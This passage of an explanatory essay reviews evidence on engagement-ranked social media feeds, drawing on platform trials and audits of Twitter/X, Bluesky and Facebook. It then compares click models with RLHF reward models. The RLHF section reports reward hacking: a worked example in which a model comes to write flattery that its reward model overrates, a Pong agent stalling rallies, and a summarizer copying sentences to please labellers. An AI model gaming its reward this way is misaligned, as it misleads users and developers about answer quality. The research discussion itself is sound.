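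| Instagram, 2020 | 3 months | Time spent fell 10% |
| Twitter, from 2016 | Years | Users saw about 38% fewer posts a day |

Workshop participants reported similar long-term experiments at other platforms, with substantial losses in both time spent and retention. This is strong evidence that engagement-ranked feeds keep people on a service, and companies can learn this without a benchmark. As in the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, session length alone doesn't show whether the extra time was well spent.

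In 2020, chronological feeds raised the share of posts from untrustworthy sources by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. Twitter's chronological group saw about 8% more "marginally abusive" posts. The normal feeds in these trials ranked posts partly by engagement, but they also demoted posts that the companies considered low quality. The chronological feeds lost much of that protection. No trial in the table tested ranking by engagement alone, so these results do not necessarily contradict Facebook's internal finding that engaging posts tend to be of lower quality.

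The 2020 trials were part of a set of studies that Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, ran with academics around that year's presidential election. Critics later disputed the results because of this timing, since the comparison group got whatever ranking Meta was using in those months. If Meta was suppressing unreliable sources more than usual because of the election, the ranked feed would look better against the chronological one than in an ordinary year.

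The election studies also measured political attitudes. Large changes to people's feeds typically moved broad measures, such as polarization, by less than 0.05 standard deviations. On a 0-to-100 scale with a standard deviation of 20, that is less than one point. An ordinary two-group experiment needs about 6,300 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.05 standard deviations, so a null result from a smaller trial is weak evidence against an effect that small.

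An average near zero can also hide larger effects on some people. A 1% change overall might be a 10% change for a tenth of users, and dieting videos that most people can ignore may harm someone with an eating disorder. Workshop participants disagreed about how common such differences are. Staff at several platforms saw them often, while others found that most ranking changes affected all groups in about the same proportion.

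### Quality ratings and the length of a test

Quality ratings score a post by a standard that doesn't depend on the viewer, such as whether it is spam or clickbait. Some come from paid raters and others from models trained on the raters' decisions. The best evidence of their effect on a company is an experiment in which Facebook removed many of its quality terms from the ranking for a random group of users. After one month, these users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than other users. The terms against clickbait and against pages filled with advertisements mattered most.

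YouTube had a similar experience when it demoted trashy and tabloid-style videos. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but within about three months it was 0.5% higher than it would have been without the change.

The length of an experiment therefore affects which feed a company builds. Launch tests typically last one or two weeks. Facebook's quality terms and YouTube's demotion of tabloids would both have failed if judged on posts seen or minutes watched over that period. If engineers on a hundred teams each launch whatever raises engagement within two weeks, the product could drift towards clickbait, even though nobody wants it and the company would earn more without it.

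Optimizing directly for retention is a hard statistical problem. Finding the best weights by experiment would take many large tests, each lasting months, so a company can try only a few of the possible combinations. It could instead look in its logs for behaviour that predicts who returns, but people who write long comments, for example, may differ from other users in ways that also make them more likely to come back. Netflix has so few cancellations that it struggles to attribute differences in them to a particular algorithm, according to Jannach and Jugovac. For the same reason, companies with subscribers often use engagement as a stand-in for retention.

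The first section proposed a test: a firm that keeps optimizing for clicks against its own interests is following habit or convenience. YouTube and Facebook both accepted short-term losses once they had evidence of a long-term gain, which looks like ordinary self-interest. Convenience explains why such evidence was rare, since engagement can be measured in days but retention takes months or years. Neither explanation requires engineers to have learned their goal from a public dataset. Companies may also be more willing to discuss cases where better content helped the business than cases where it didn't, so these examples probably overstate how often it does.

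Workshop participants had some rules of thumb about which kinds of engagement predict retention. Longer, more effortful and more deliberate actions tend to be better predictors, so a long comment is a better sign than a short one, and saving a post is also a good sign. X seems to disagree about saving, because in Mick's reading a bookmark adds nothing to a post's score.

In a 2020 study, Facebook's researchers found that comments that drew reactions from people of different political views tended to be much better than comments popular with one side. A system can use this without surveying users, because it only has to count the same reactions while taking into account who gave them.

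Quality ratings do not necessarily represent what users want. YouTube writes that it doesn't want to recommend videos claiming that the Earth is flat, even though some viewers may report being very satisfied by them. The company is deliberately overriding both users' behaviour and their stated preferences, which may be right but is a different aim from giving people what they would endorse.

### Asking users about single posts

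A survey about a single post comes closer to that aim. Platforms ask, for instance, whether the post was worth the user's time or whether the user wants more like it. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop were already using such surveys. An important advantage is that the company can survey a random sample of users, whereas likes and comments come disproportionately from a small, very active minority.

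As at YouTube, the answers are too rare to use directly for ranking a feed, so companies train models to predict them. One platform reported that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with the real answers, accounting for roughly 4% of the variation. Such predictions are a poor guide to what one person thinks of one post, but they can still shift the average quality of a feed when the system applies them to billions of choices.

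Small changes in the wording of a survey question can change the answers. People respond differently when asked whether a post makes them angry than when asked whether it would make people angry. On five-point scales, they rarely choose anything below four. In one survey, YouTube dealt with this by offering "not good" and four degrees of praise, up to "absolutely outstanding". Companies can also choose a question based on the answers it produces. Former Facebook employees have said that the company settled on "good for the world" because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation.

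Two of Facebook's tests suggest that these signals improve what people see. In a 15-day test in 2020, adding predicted "worth your time" answers to the ranking of political posts cut views of misinformation by 12%. In another test, the company trained a model on light forms of negative feedback, such as tapping the X in the corner of a post. Using the model in the ranking raised "worth your time" scores by 3.3% and reduced viral inflammatory content by 8% to 10%. The second result is especially useful because the company changed the ranking with one kind of signal and checked the effect with another.

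The evidence that surveys help retention is weaker than Cunningham and colleagues suggest in their abstract, where they write that platforms can increase retention by asking users what they want to see. In the body of the paper, they write that several platforms had found a correlation between predicted survey answers and long-term retention, that other surveys had shown no such correlation, and that they knew of no clear public evidence. Several of them work at platforms and may well have seen convincing results, but nobody outside can check those results.

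### User controls and court records

Few people who dislike their feed change it, although companies often point out that they can. On most platforms, fewer than 10% of people use any control other than the follow button, and on Twitter between 1% and 10% had switched off the algorithmic feed.

Low use of a setting is poor evidence that users are content without it. In a 2023 lawsuit against Meta, Massachusetts quoted a 2021 internal document about hiding the number of likes on posts. When users had to turn the feature on, 0.72% of them did, but when it was on by default, 35% left it on. Users had the same options in both cases, so the company's choice of default largely determined how many of them hid the counts. According to 2022 documents that the state also quoted, young users rarely changed their settings and found it overwhelming to try to change their notifications.

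These records are evidence of what Meta knew about defaults, but they don't show that the default harmed anyone. They also come from a party that chose its quotations to help win a case. In Instagram's own research, hiding likes reduced reports of negative social comparison by 2% and had no effect on general well-being.

Making controls easier to find increases their use, tenfold on one platform. But Stray and colleagues cite research in which placebo controls, which were not connected to the ranking, may have increased users' satisfaction. They also cite research in which people failed to notice large effects of working controls.

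### The defence that engagement is one signal among many

YouTube tells its critics that its system learns from over 80 billion pieces of information a day and that no single one decides what people see. YouTube's *Recommendations* lists viewing behaviour, likes, dislikes, subscriptions and surveys, along with the channel's reputation and quality. The company adds that it can override all the signals of what viewers like to meet its responsibility to society.

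The description is accurate as far as outsiders can tell. Cunningham and colleagues report that the core of a ranking formula is typically a weighted sum of engagement predictions. They also report that formulas often have hundreds of extra terms, and Facebook's two-year experiment shows that some of these make a real difference. But most of the positive signals that X has published are different kinds of engagement, so a large number of signals doesn't show that a system has any other goal.

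YouTube's second argument is that it has no reason to promote borderline content, its term for videos that come close to breaking its rules. Many advertisers refuse to appear beside such videos, so the company loses revenue when people watch them. YouTube also says it has seen no evidence that they are more engaging than other videos on average. It gives the example of flat-Earth videos, which it says get far fewer views than videos saying the Earth is round. This is hard to reconcile with what Zuckerberg wrote about Facebook. The two services may differ, but view counts can't establish that. YouTube began demoting borderline videos in 2019, and a video that the system rarely recommends will get few views however engaging it is.

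## Independent audits and field experiments on social media feeds

Independent researchers can test a feed without the company's help. They often ask volunteers to install a browser extension that copies the posts a site sends or reorders them before the volunteers see them. Most of the studies below concern X, called Twitter until mid-2023. They test whether engagement ranking shows people posts they don't want or changes how people feel about each other. They don't test whether public click datasets led engineers to rank feeds this way.

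### Asking people about the tweets in their feeds

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, audited Twitter in February 2023 with 806 American users. A browser extension copied the first ten tweets the ranking algorithm had chosen for each person and covered the page so that they couldn't read the tweets beforehand. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each person followed. They shuffled the two sets together and asked several questions about each tweet, including whether the person wanted to be shown tweets like it. Everyone rated both feeds, so differences between people can't explain differences between the feeds' ratings.

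The table shows how the algorithm's tweets differed from the chronological ones, in standard deviations (SD). The SD measures how much the chronological tweets varied.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Author's hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
| Reader's opinion of the other political side | −0.17 |
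| Reader wants tweets like this, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants tweets like this, political tweets only | −0.18 |

Among political tweets, 62% of those the algorithm chose expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological feed, and 46% expressed hostility towards the other side, compared with 38%. The researchers also used GPT-4 to rate the tweets, in case readers were misjudging their opponents' tone, and got similar results.

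The last two rows are the most direct evidence on whether users endorse what engagement ranking gives them. People slightly preferred the algorithm's tweets overall, but they wanted its political tweets less than those in a chronological feed. This drop of 0.18 SD is modest. Suppose wanting a tweet scores 1, indifference 0 and not wanting it −1, with a standard deviation of 0.8. The drop is then equivalent to users going from wanting to not wanting about seven in every hundred political tweets.

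Twitter's own trial found that the algorithm greatly increased the number of posts people saw, but in the audit it had only a tiny effect on how much people said they wanted the posts they were shown. A similar gap appears in Kleinberg and colleagues' model of users who can't stop scrolling.

Milli and colleagues also tried building each person a new feed from the ten tweets they most wanted, out of the 20 or so they had rated. This feed was less angry, partisan and hostile than the engagement feed. But it was less partisan almost entirely because it had fewer tweets from the other political side, and less hostile mainly because it had fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. Ranking tweets by what people say they want could therefore reinforce their existing beliefs.

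Changing how ties were broken largely fixed this. With only three possible answers, many tweets tied, and the researchers had been breaking ties at random. When they broke ties in favor of tweets without hostility, the feed became much less hostile and didn't increase people's exposure to their own side. The feed's total stated-preference rating stayed the same, since tied tweets have equal ratings.

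The re-ranking used people's actual answers, while a platform would have to rely on much less accurate predictions. But a platform could choose from far more than 20 tweets and might find civil ones from the other side that people would welcome. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and the audit captured only a snapshot of their feeds.

### Comparing X's feed with people's values

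Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, asked 715 American X users in late 2024 about their values rather than about single posts. They used a standard list of 19 basic values, including caring, tradition and conformity to rules. A language model trained on human judgements labelled the values expressed in posts. The researchers then estimated which values made a post from a followed account more likely to reach the "For You" feed.

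The study compared each person's ranking of values with the algorithm's using rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. For example, suppose someone ranks four values in the order caring, independence, tradition and status, and the algorithm promotes them in the order tradition, independence, status and caring. The correlation is −0.4.

Posts from the accounts people followed matched their values fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.302. The values that the algorithm promoted had an average correlation of −0.150 with people's own. The results differed by party:

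| Compared with the user's own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values the algorithm promotes | −0.229 | −0.041 |
| The same, in a repeat study | −0.199 | +0.037 |
| Values users think it promotes | 0.031 | 0.162 |
| Values in posts users liked | 0.254 | 0.222 |
| Values in posts users reposted | 0.408 | 0.284 |
| Values in posts users replied to | −0.070 | 0.056 |

There is good evidence of a mismatch between X's feed and Democrats' values. For Republicans, the correlation is close to zero and changed sign in the repeat study, so the feed may be roughly neutral towards their values or even slightly favorable. The researchers seem to have estimated what the algorithm promotes by pooling many users' feeds. If so, the correlations compare each person's values with what X promotes overall, and an individual's feed could suit them better than the correlations indicate.

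Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies explain why an algorithm that learns from people's behaviour would promote values they don't hold. People like and repost what they agree with, but they also reply to posts in order to argue, and Twitter's 2023 formula weighted predicted replies far more heavily than predicted likes. An algorithm that treats angry replies as a sign of interest will show people more posts that anger them.

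The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The engagement data cover 961 actions by 149 people, and about 65 of those actions (6.8%) were replies. The researchers say others still need to test the mechanism with an experiment. Stanford University's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* goes beyond the paper's findings when it states that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. In the paper, likes and reposts, which were far more common than replies, went to posts that matched people's values.

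If engagement misrepresents people's values, a feed could instead rank posts by the values users state. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) describes controls that let users set the weight of each value. In experiments with 141 and 250 people, users could shape feeds to reflect their values, and the results differed substantially from engagement-driven feeds. Epstein told Stanford University that re-ranking by stated values is not a cure-all and could produce feeds that do little more than reflect personal tastes. The Twitter audit's re-ranking carries the same risk.

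### An engagement feed built by researchers

X's live ranking uses other factors besides engagement predictions, and outsiders can't switch them off. Auditors therefore can't separate the effects of optimizing for engagement from those of the company's other choices. Researchers can avoid this problem on the social network Bluesky, where anyone can build a feed.

Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* describes an experiment that William Brady and colleagues published in Nature in 2026. They randomly assigned 2,000 American Bluesky users to one of three feeds for the eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election. One feed ranked posts by predicted engagement, and another was chronological. The researchers designed the third, called "diversified extremity", to limit the influence of extreme users.

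Moral outrage and political content were about 37% more common in the engagement feed than in the chronological one before the election, and nearly 80% more common after it. People with the engagement feed also came to see their network as more hostile to the other party, and underestimated how inappropriate other users found toxic posts. But their posting, liking and sharing did not differ significantly from those of people with the chronological feed.

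The academics who built this feed earned nothing from the clicks, but it still promoted outrage. Optimizing for predicted engagement can therefore promote outrage without a commercial motive. This doesn't weaken the rival explanation for why companies chose that target, since the experimenters chose it to imitate commercial feeds.

The reviewers' correspondence in Nature's *Peer Review File* explains how the researchers planned the diversified feed. It starts with the output of the engagement model and leaves non-political posts in that order. It then re-ranks the political posts by three criteria, in order of priority:

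- the author is unlikely to be a "super poster", someone who posts more than five times in 24 hours
- the post is unlikely to be toxic
- the post is likely to contribute to a constructive discussion.

The researchers argued that a small group of very active and extreme partisans writes most toxic political posts, so demoting that group brings the feed closer to what ordinary users think. In a pilot with simulated feeds, 4.3% of posts in the engagement feed and 2.8% in the diversified feed were toxic, compared with 2.9% of all English-language Bluesky posts. The engagement feed's rate was 48% higher than the overall rate, but the difference amounts to 14 extra toxic posts per thousand.

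In the experiment, the diversified feed showed people less outrage and toxicity than the engagement feed and gave them a more accurate idea of how acceptable others found toxic posts. After the election, its users also reported enjoying Bluesky more than users of the engagement feed did. This is evidence that a less hostile feed can still be enjoyable. However, the feed applied all three criteria together, so the experiment can't show which of them helped. Bluesky's users also lean left, and people elsewhere may enjoy different things.

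### Moving hostile posts up and down

Researchers can also keep a platform's own feed and move only certain posts. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that did this on X in the summer of 2024. Science published the study in November 2025. Affective polarization means disliking the people who support another party, rather than disagreeing with its policies.

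A language model scored political posts for eight attitudes, such as partisan animosity, support for partisan violence and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. A post counted as hostile if it expressed at least four of them. After three days of normal use, an extension re-ranked participants' feeds for a week. In one experiment, with 727 people, it moved hostile posts far down the feed for a randomly chosen group. In the other, with 529 people, it added hostile posts that agreed with the user's politics.

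People rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who saw more ended up 2.48 degrees colder than theirs. The researchers equate the size of each change to about three years of long-term growth in US polarization. The estimates are imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals of 0.15 to 4.06 and −4.79 to −0.17, but the two experiments moved feelings in opposite directions, which supports the finding. Nearly three-quarters of participants noticed no effect of the extension on their experience, so few were likely to be giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

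Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in engagement and concluded that any effect would be small. However, people in the control group reposted 0.74% of posts, while those who saw fewer hostile posts reposted 0.46%, over a third less. The difference could easily be chance in a sample this size, but the experiment can't rule out a loss large enough to matter to a company.

The experiment shows that hostile posts affect people, but it gives mixed evidence on whether engagement ranking favors such posts. Political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. A system that optimizes for engagement might therefore increase hostility mostly by showing more politics. The Twitter audit suggests that this isn't the only cause, since the political tweets chosen by that algorithm were angrier than those in the chronological feed.

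*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) used a much larger experiment to test whether the benefit lasts. In it, 9,386 people used an extension that changed their feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the same election. The researchers compared the normal feeds with five alternatives. Two moved up posts with qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning, and one of these also moved down insults and moral outrage. A third replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to value. The fourth showed posts that defy political stereotypes, and the fifth added news from credible sources.

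Across all five, polarization fell by 0.027 SD, and the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other party narrowed by about 1.5 degrees. Time on X rose by 19 seconds a day, while time on Facebook fell by 22 seconds and on Reddit by 12. Only the results on X therefore matched the paper's subtitle, which describes reducing polarization "without Sacrificing Engagement". People also reported slightly fewer good experiences on the platforms, and there was no effect on their well-being or knowledge of the news.

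The extension worked only on desktop computers, so participants still saw the usual feeds on their phones. Stray and colleagues expect the effect would be bigger if a platform made the change itself, because people would also have a reason to write different posts. This is reasonable, but the experiment couldn't test it.

None of the five feeds relied on what participants said they wanted. A feed can make people less hostile to their opponents and still please them slightly less, so evidence about polarization doesn't show whether users endorse their feeds. The Twitter audit and the Bluesky enjoyment scores are therefore more relevant to the claim, though they come from smaller studies.

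### Why a chronological feed is not a neutral baseline

Several of these studies measure an algorithm's influence by comparing its feed with a chronological one. An experiment on X shows that the algorithm also influences the chronological feed, so this comparison doesn't isolate the algorithm's effect.

In *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 active American users to X's algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. About three-quarters had already been using the algorithmic feed, so the researchers could study the effects of both switching it on and switching it off.

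Switching on X's algorithmic feed made people use the platform more and moved their political views 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. For example, 40.9% of people switched to the algorithmic feed held a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, compared with 33.4% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on views. Neither change altered affective polarization.

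The accounts people follow probably explain much of this asymmetry. Among people who had been on the chronological feed, 11.7% of those who switched to the algorithm followed a conservative account at the end, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed. Switching also led to 60% more posts from conservative accounts in people's chronological feeds. Someone who later turns the algorithm off still follows those accounts and sees their posts.

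The two groups may also differ in ways the researchers couldn't measure, since choosing the chronological feed takes some effort. Gauthier and colleagues found the same asymmetry after adjusting for age, education and other characteristics, but they acknowledge that a trait such as a desire for control could still contribute.

This result helps explain why Meta's election studies found no political effect from switching to chronological feeds. It also means that the Twitter audit may have underestimated the algorithm's influence, because earlier recommendations had probably put some of the accounts in its chronological feed. Posts written to suit the algorithm also reach both feeds, as in Facebook's own experiments. Eckles (2021), quoted in *algorithmic displacement of social trust*, warned that comparing two rankings of the same content can be substantially misleading.

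A chronological feed favors people who post a lot, even without recommendations. If someone follows 21 accounts, and one posts 40 times a day while the others each post twice, that one account supplies half of the feed. The Bluesky researchers distinguished between a feed that represents posts and one that represents users. A chronological feed is closer to the first, so if the most active users are also the most extreme, it will make a community look more extreme than it is.

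### How the choice of groups affects the result

An audit's answer can also depend on how the researchers group people and content. One example is whether engagement ranking confines people to posts from their own political side. In the Twitter audit, the algorithm on average showed people more political tweets from the other side, whose share rose from 11% in the chronological feed to 16% in the algorithmic one. The share from the reader's own side rose from 48% to 50%.

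Gauthier and colleagues analyzed Democrats separately from Republicans and independents. The algorithm raised the conservative share of political posts from 5.4% to 9.3% for Democrats, and from 52.4% to 54.2% for Republicans and independents. Democrats therefore saw more from the other side, while Republicans and independents saw slightly more from the side they already favored, a difference that an average over all users would hide.

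The result can reverse when groups are defined differently. Milli and colleagues contrast their Twitter audit, which used political groups, with a study of Facebook by Agan and others, which defined people's own group by race or religion. In the Facebook study, ranking by engagement increased exposure to people's own group and ranking by stated preference reduced it. In the Twitter audit, ranking by stated preference risked narrowing people's feeds. People may prefer their own race or religion on impulse but prefer their own political side even after some thought. If so, asking them what they want would correct the first bias but preserve the second.

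Findings about which values a feed promotes also depend on how finely the values are grouped. Epstein and colleagues found that X promoted individualist values more than collectivist ones overall. But when they divided each group into smaller clusters, both the most strongly promoted cluster (tradition, conformity and security) and the most strongly demoted one (which includes caring and concern for others) were collectivist. These two effects largely cancelled out in the overall comparison, so a critic and a defender of X could each choose a level of detail that suited their case.

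### Larger effects on feeds than on people

In all these experiments, ranking affected what people saw much more than what they thought or did. On X, news organizations wrote 26.7% of the posts in the chronological feed and 11.3% in the algorithmic one, yet switching to the algorithm shifted political views by only about an eighth of a standard deviation. On Bluesky, the engagement feed contained far more outrage but had no significant effect on posting, liking or sharing.

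This is partly because a ranking algorithm directly determines what a feed contains. One of Nature's reviewers complained that measuring outrage in each feed was more a check that the experiment had worked than a discovery. The Bluesky researchers replied that previous work had tested narrower categories, such as toxicity and anger, and that nobody had established whether engagement ranking amplifies moral and emotional content more generally. Both points are reasonable, since the result was easy to expect but still needed measuring.

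People's behavior also depends on their habits, their friends and the news they get elsewhere, and a new feed changes none of these. In the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues, people who saw fewer hostile posts were about 5 points less angry on a 100-point scale when asked while scrolling. In a survey after the experiment, there was no significant difference in their emotions.

Effects on people are also harder to detect. Gauthier and colleagues could compare over 268,000 posts from each kind of feed, but they had fewer than 5,000 people. The Bluesky experiment divided 2,000 people among three feeds, so a single comparison between two groups has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.15 SD. Weekly surveys and daily activity records make smaller differences detectable, but another reviewer of the plan doubted that this would be enough, citing an earlier experiment with 17,635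 people that had found effects on polarization of only 0.03 to 0.06 SD. The lack of a significant change in posting on Bluesky is therefore weak evidence that the feed had no effect on behaviour, especially over periods longer than eight weeks.

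## How click models and language-model reward models compare

The feeds in those experiments choose among posts people have written, whereas a chatbot writes its own text. The claim about engagement datasets still extends to chatbots because developers also train language models on records of what people preferred. The two fields use nearly identical formulas, but both could have taken them from older statistics.

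### How RLHF works

After its initial training, a language model can only continue text. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a Meta model asked to complete "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It supplied the right name and then went on to gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Developers therefore first train the model on examples of questions with good answers. OpenAI's InstructGPT, whose 2022 recipe became the standard one, used about 10,000 of these. RLHF then has three steps:

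1. People read a prompt and two or more answers from the model, and pick the best answer.
2. Developers fit a reward model to these choices. It is usually a copy of the language model that outputs a single number, and training adjusts it until the answers people picked tend to score higher than the ones they rejected. InstructGPT's reward model used 33,000 prompts.
3. The language model answers more prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT), the reward model scores the answers, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely.

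A penalty in the last step keeps the model near its starting point. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the method to OpenAI's GPT-2. For a prompt x and an answer y, they replaced the reward r(x, y) with

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β ln [ π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) ].

Here ρ(y|x) is the probability that the starting model writes y, π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training does, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If training has made an answer 20 times as likely and β is 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 × ln 20 = 0.30. The average of the logarithm over answers from the model in training is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

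The penalty is needed because a reward model is reliable only for text similar to its training data. When Ziegler and colleagues rewarded a model for positive sentiment and left out the penalty, it wrote strings such as "easily easily easily!"

### The formulas side by side

A neural click model computes a score u for each item and converts it to a probability with the sigmoid function, σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ). Training minimizes log loss, also called cross-entropy. A model that predicts thumbs-up reactions to a chatbot works the same way. Other models learn from pairs, and their loss depends only on the difference between the two scores.

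| Model | Training example | Loss for one example |
|---|---|---|
| Click model | An item, with s = 1 if the person clicked and 0 if not | −[s ln σ(u) + (1 − s) ln(1 − σ(u))] |
| Thumbs-up model | An answer, with s = 1 if the user gave a thumbs-up and 0 if not | −[s ln σ(u) + (1 − s) ln(1 − σ(u))] |
| Bayesian Personalized Ranking (BPR) | An item the user interacted with and one they didn't | −ln σ(first score − second score) |
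| Bradley–Terry reward model | The answer a person chose and the one they rejected | −ln σ(first score − second score) |

BPR is the 2009 method that Rendle and colleagues tested on Netflix data without the star values. Its full objective also includes a term that discourages large parameters. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), a report on Meta's chatbot characters, describes a system that uses both kinds of loss. The system fits a Bradley–Terry model to annotators' choices and cross-entropy models to users' reactions, such as whether a user gives a thumbs-up or continues the conversation.

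Suppose a model gives one item a score of 1.2 and another 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the model predicts that a person will prefer the first with probability σ(0.8) = 0.69. If the person does, the loss is −ln 0.69 = 0.37. If the person prefers the second, the loss is −ln 0.31 = 1.17, and training narrows the gap between the scores. The calculation is the same whether the items are songs or answers to a medical question.

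When a reward model is trained only on pairs, adding 100 to both scores in a pair would change nothing, so the scores don't show whether either item is good. A click model's predictions do, if clicks are the standard, because it can predict that a visitor is unlikely to click on anything on the page. Ziegler and colleagues had to choose a zero point for their reward model, and they used the average score of the starting model's answers.

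The two fields also grade their models in similar ways. Rendle and colleagues showed that BPR optimizes a smooth substitute for AUC, the share of pairs ordered correctly, calculated separately for each user. Developers often test a reward model with a similar measure, the share of held-out comparisons in which the chosen answer gets the higher score. In both cases, a good result means that the model predicts people's choices, which may be mistaken.

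*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) made the resemblance closer by fitting a language model to preference pairs without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Its score for an answer is β times the logarithm of the ratio of the answer's probability after this training to its probability before. BPR also has no separate reward model, because the same model learns from the pairs and ranks the recommendations.

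### Rejected items that nobody saw

In RLHF, the person choosing between two answers has seen both, whereas the "rejected" item in BPR is one the user hasn't interacted with. They may dislike it, or they may never have come across it. For example, if someone has played 200 songs from a catalogue of 100,000 and would enjoy 2,000 of the rest, they would enjoy about 2% of randomly drawn "rejected" songs.

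*Optimizing Search Engines using Clickthrough Data* (Joachims, 2002) describes how to infer preferences between search results from clicks. In one example, a person searched for "support vector machine" and clicked on the first, third and seventh results. Assuming that people read from the top down, this person saw the second result before clicking on the third, which suggests that they preferred the third. By the same reasoning, they preferred the seventh result to the second, fourth, fifth and sixth. An eye-tracking study, *Accurately interpreting clickthrough data as implicit feedback* (Joachims, Granka and colleagues, 2005), later found that clicks are biased but that preferences inferred this way are reasonably accurate on average.

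Joachims warned against treating a click as proof of relevance. Users of a university search engine clicked on about the sixth result on average with each of three ranking methods, even though people judged the methods substantially different in quality. The users seemed to click on the most promising links available, however good those were. Similarly, an annotator who has to choose between two poor answers can only pick the one that seems better.

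Labellers who see both answers can still find them hard to compare, because two answers from the same model are often similar. When Ziegler and colleagues independently picked the best of four texts, they agreed with each other only about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. The hired labellers agreed with each other, and with the researchers, 38% to 46% of the time. In BPR, by contrast, many pairs are easy to compare, but some of the items counted as rejected were never rejected by the user.

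### Choosing items and writing them

A recommender chooses from existing items. If its click model overrates a dull video, people are shown that video, and retraining lowers its score once enough of them ignore it. A language model can write almost anything, so reinforcement learning can lead it to produce text that the reward model overrates, including text that no person would have written.

Ziegler and colleagues give a formula for the best solution under a given reward model and penalty. The probability of each answer should be proportional to ρ(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β). Suppose the starting model writes answer A, with a score of 1.2, and answer B, with a score of 0.4, equally often. About one time in a million it writes C, a piece of empty flattery that the reward model mistakenly scores at 5. The table shows how often the trained model would write each answer as the penalty weakens:

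| β | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 31% | 0.006% |
| 0.5 | 83% | 17% | 0.3% |
| 0.3 | 59% | 4% | 37% |
| 0.2 | 0.3% | under 0.01% | 99.7% |

Lowering β, which weakens the penalty, helps at first because the model writes the better ordinary answer more often. But if β falls much further, the model writes almost only flattery. A recommender choosing among three articles could fail in the same way, but only if somebody had already written C, the flattering one.

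Developers can correct such errors by asking people to compare the model's newest answers and then retraining the reward model. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, tested what happens without this step. They trained programs to play video games and control simulated robots, using people's comparisons of one- to two-second clips. When they collected all the comparisons at the start, the program playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and kept the same rally going indefinitely. Ziegler and colleagues found that fresh comparisons improved summaries but made little difference to simpler tasks, such as writing in a cheerful style.

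The contrast with recommenders is smaller over longer periods, because people who supply content also learn what scores well. The operators who copied popular Facebook posts were searching for high-scoring items by hand. But a language model can search much faster. In the GPT-2 experiments, the model wrote two million answers in a single training run.

### Annotators and users

Paid annotators follow instructions. Christiano and colleagues gave their contractors a one- or two-sentence description of each task, and Ziegler and colleagues told labellers that a good summary accurately states the important points. A user who taps a thumbs-up has no instructions and may mean that the answer was correct, funny or flattering.

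An accident in the GPT-2 experiments showed how strongly instructions can influence a model. Labellers were told to choose the most positive continuation of a story but to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative. A bug then reversed the signs of both the reward and the penalty while the researchers were asleep. By the end of training, the model was continuing even innocent openings with sexually explicit text.

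Annotators' choices are also a proxy, even when developers word the instructions carefully. The labellers in that project preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles, although the model mostly copied whole sentences from the source. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some labellers checked for copying as a quick test of accuracy, since the instructions penalized inaccuracy but not copying. The copied summaries were in fact accurate in 55 of the 60 cases the researchers checked. But the researchers called the model a "smart copier", and they had wanted one that could summarize.

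Unlike annotators, who judge every pair they are given, users react only when they choose to. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict whether users of Meta's chatbot would give an answer a heart-shaped "Love" reaction. Only about 0.1% of messages received one, so they raised the share to 10% in the training data, much as Criteo had removed unclicked ads from its contest log. They argue that expert annotators may not share everyday users' priorities. This is reasonable, but the few people who leave reactions may not be typical users either.

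Developers can also instruct annotators to judge engagement. Nie and colleagues had annotators rank pairs of answers by how engaging they were. A Bradley–Terry model trained on those rankings serves much the same goal as a click model, even though the data contains no clicks. Whether a language model is trained to optimize engagement therefore depends more on what developers ask people to judge than on the choice of formula.

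### Where the methods came from

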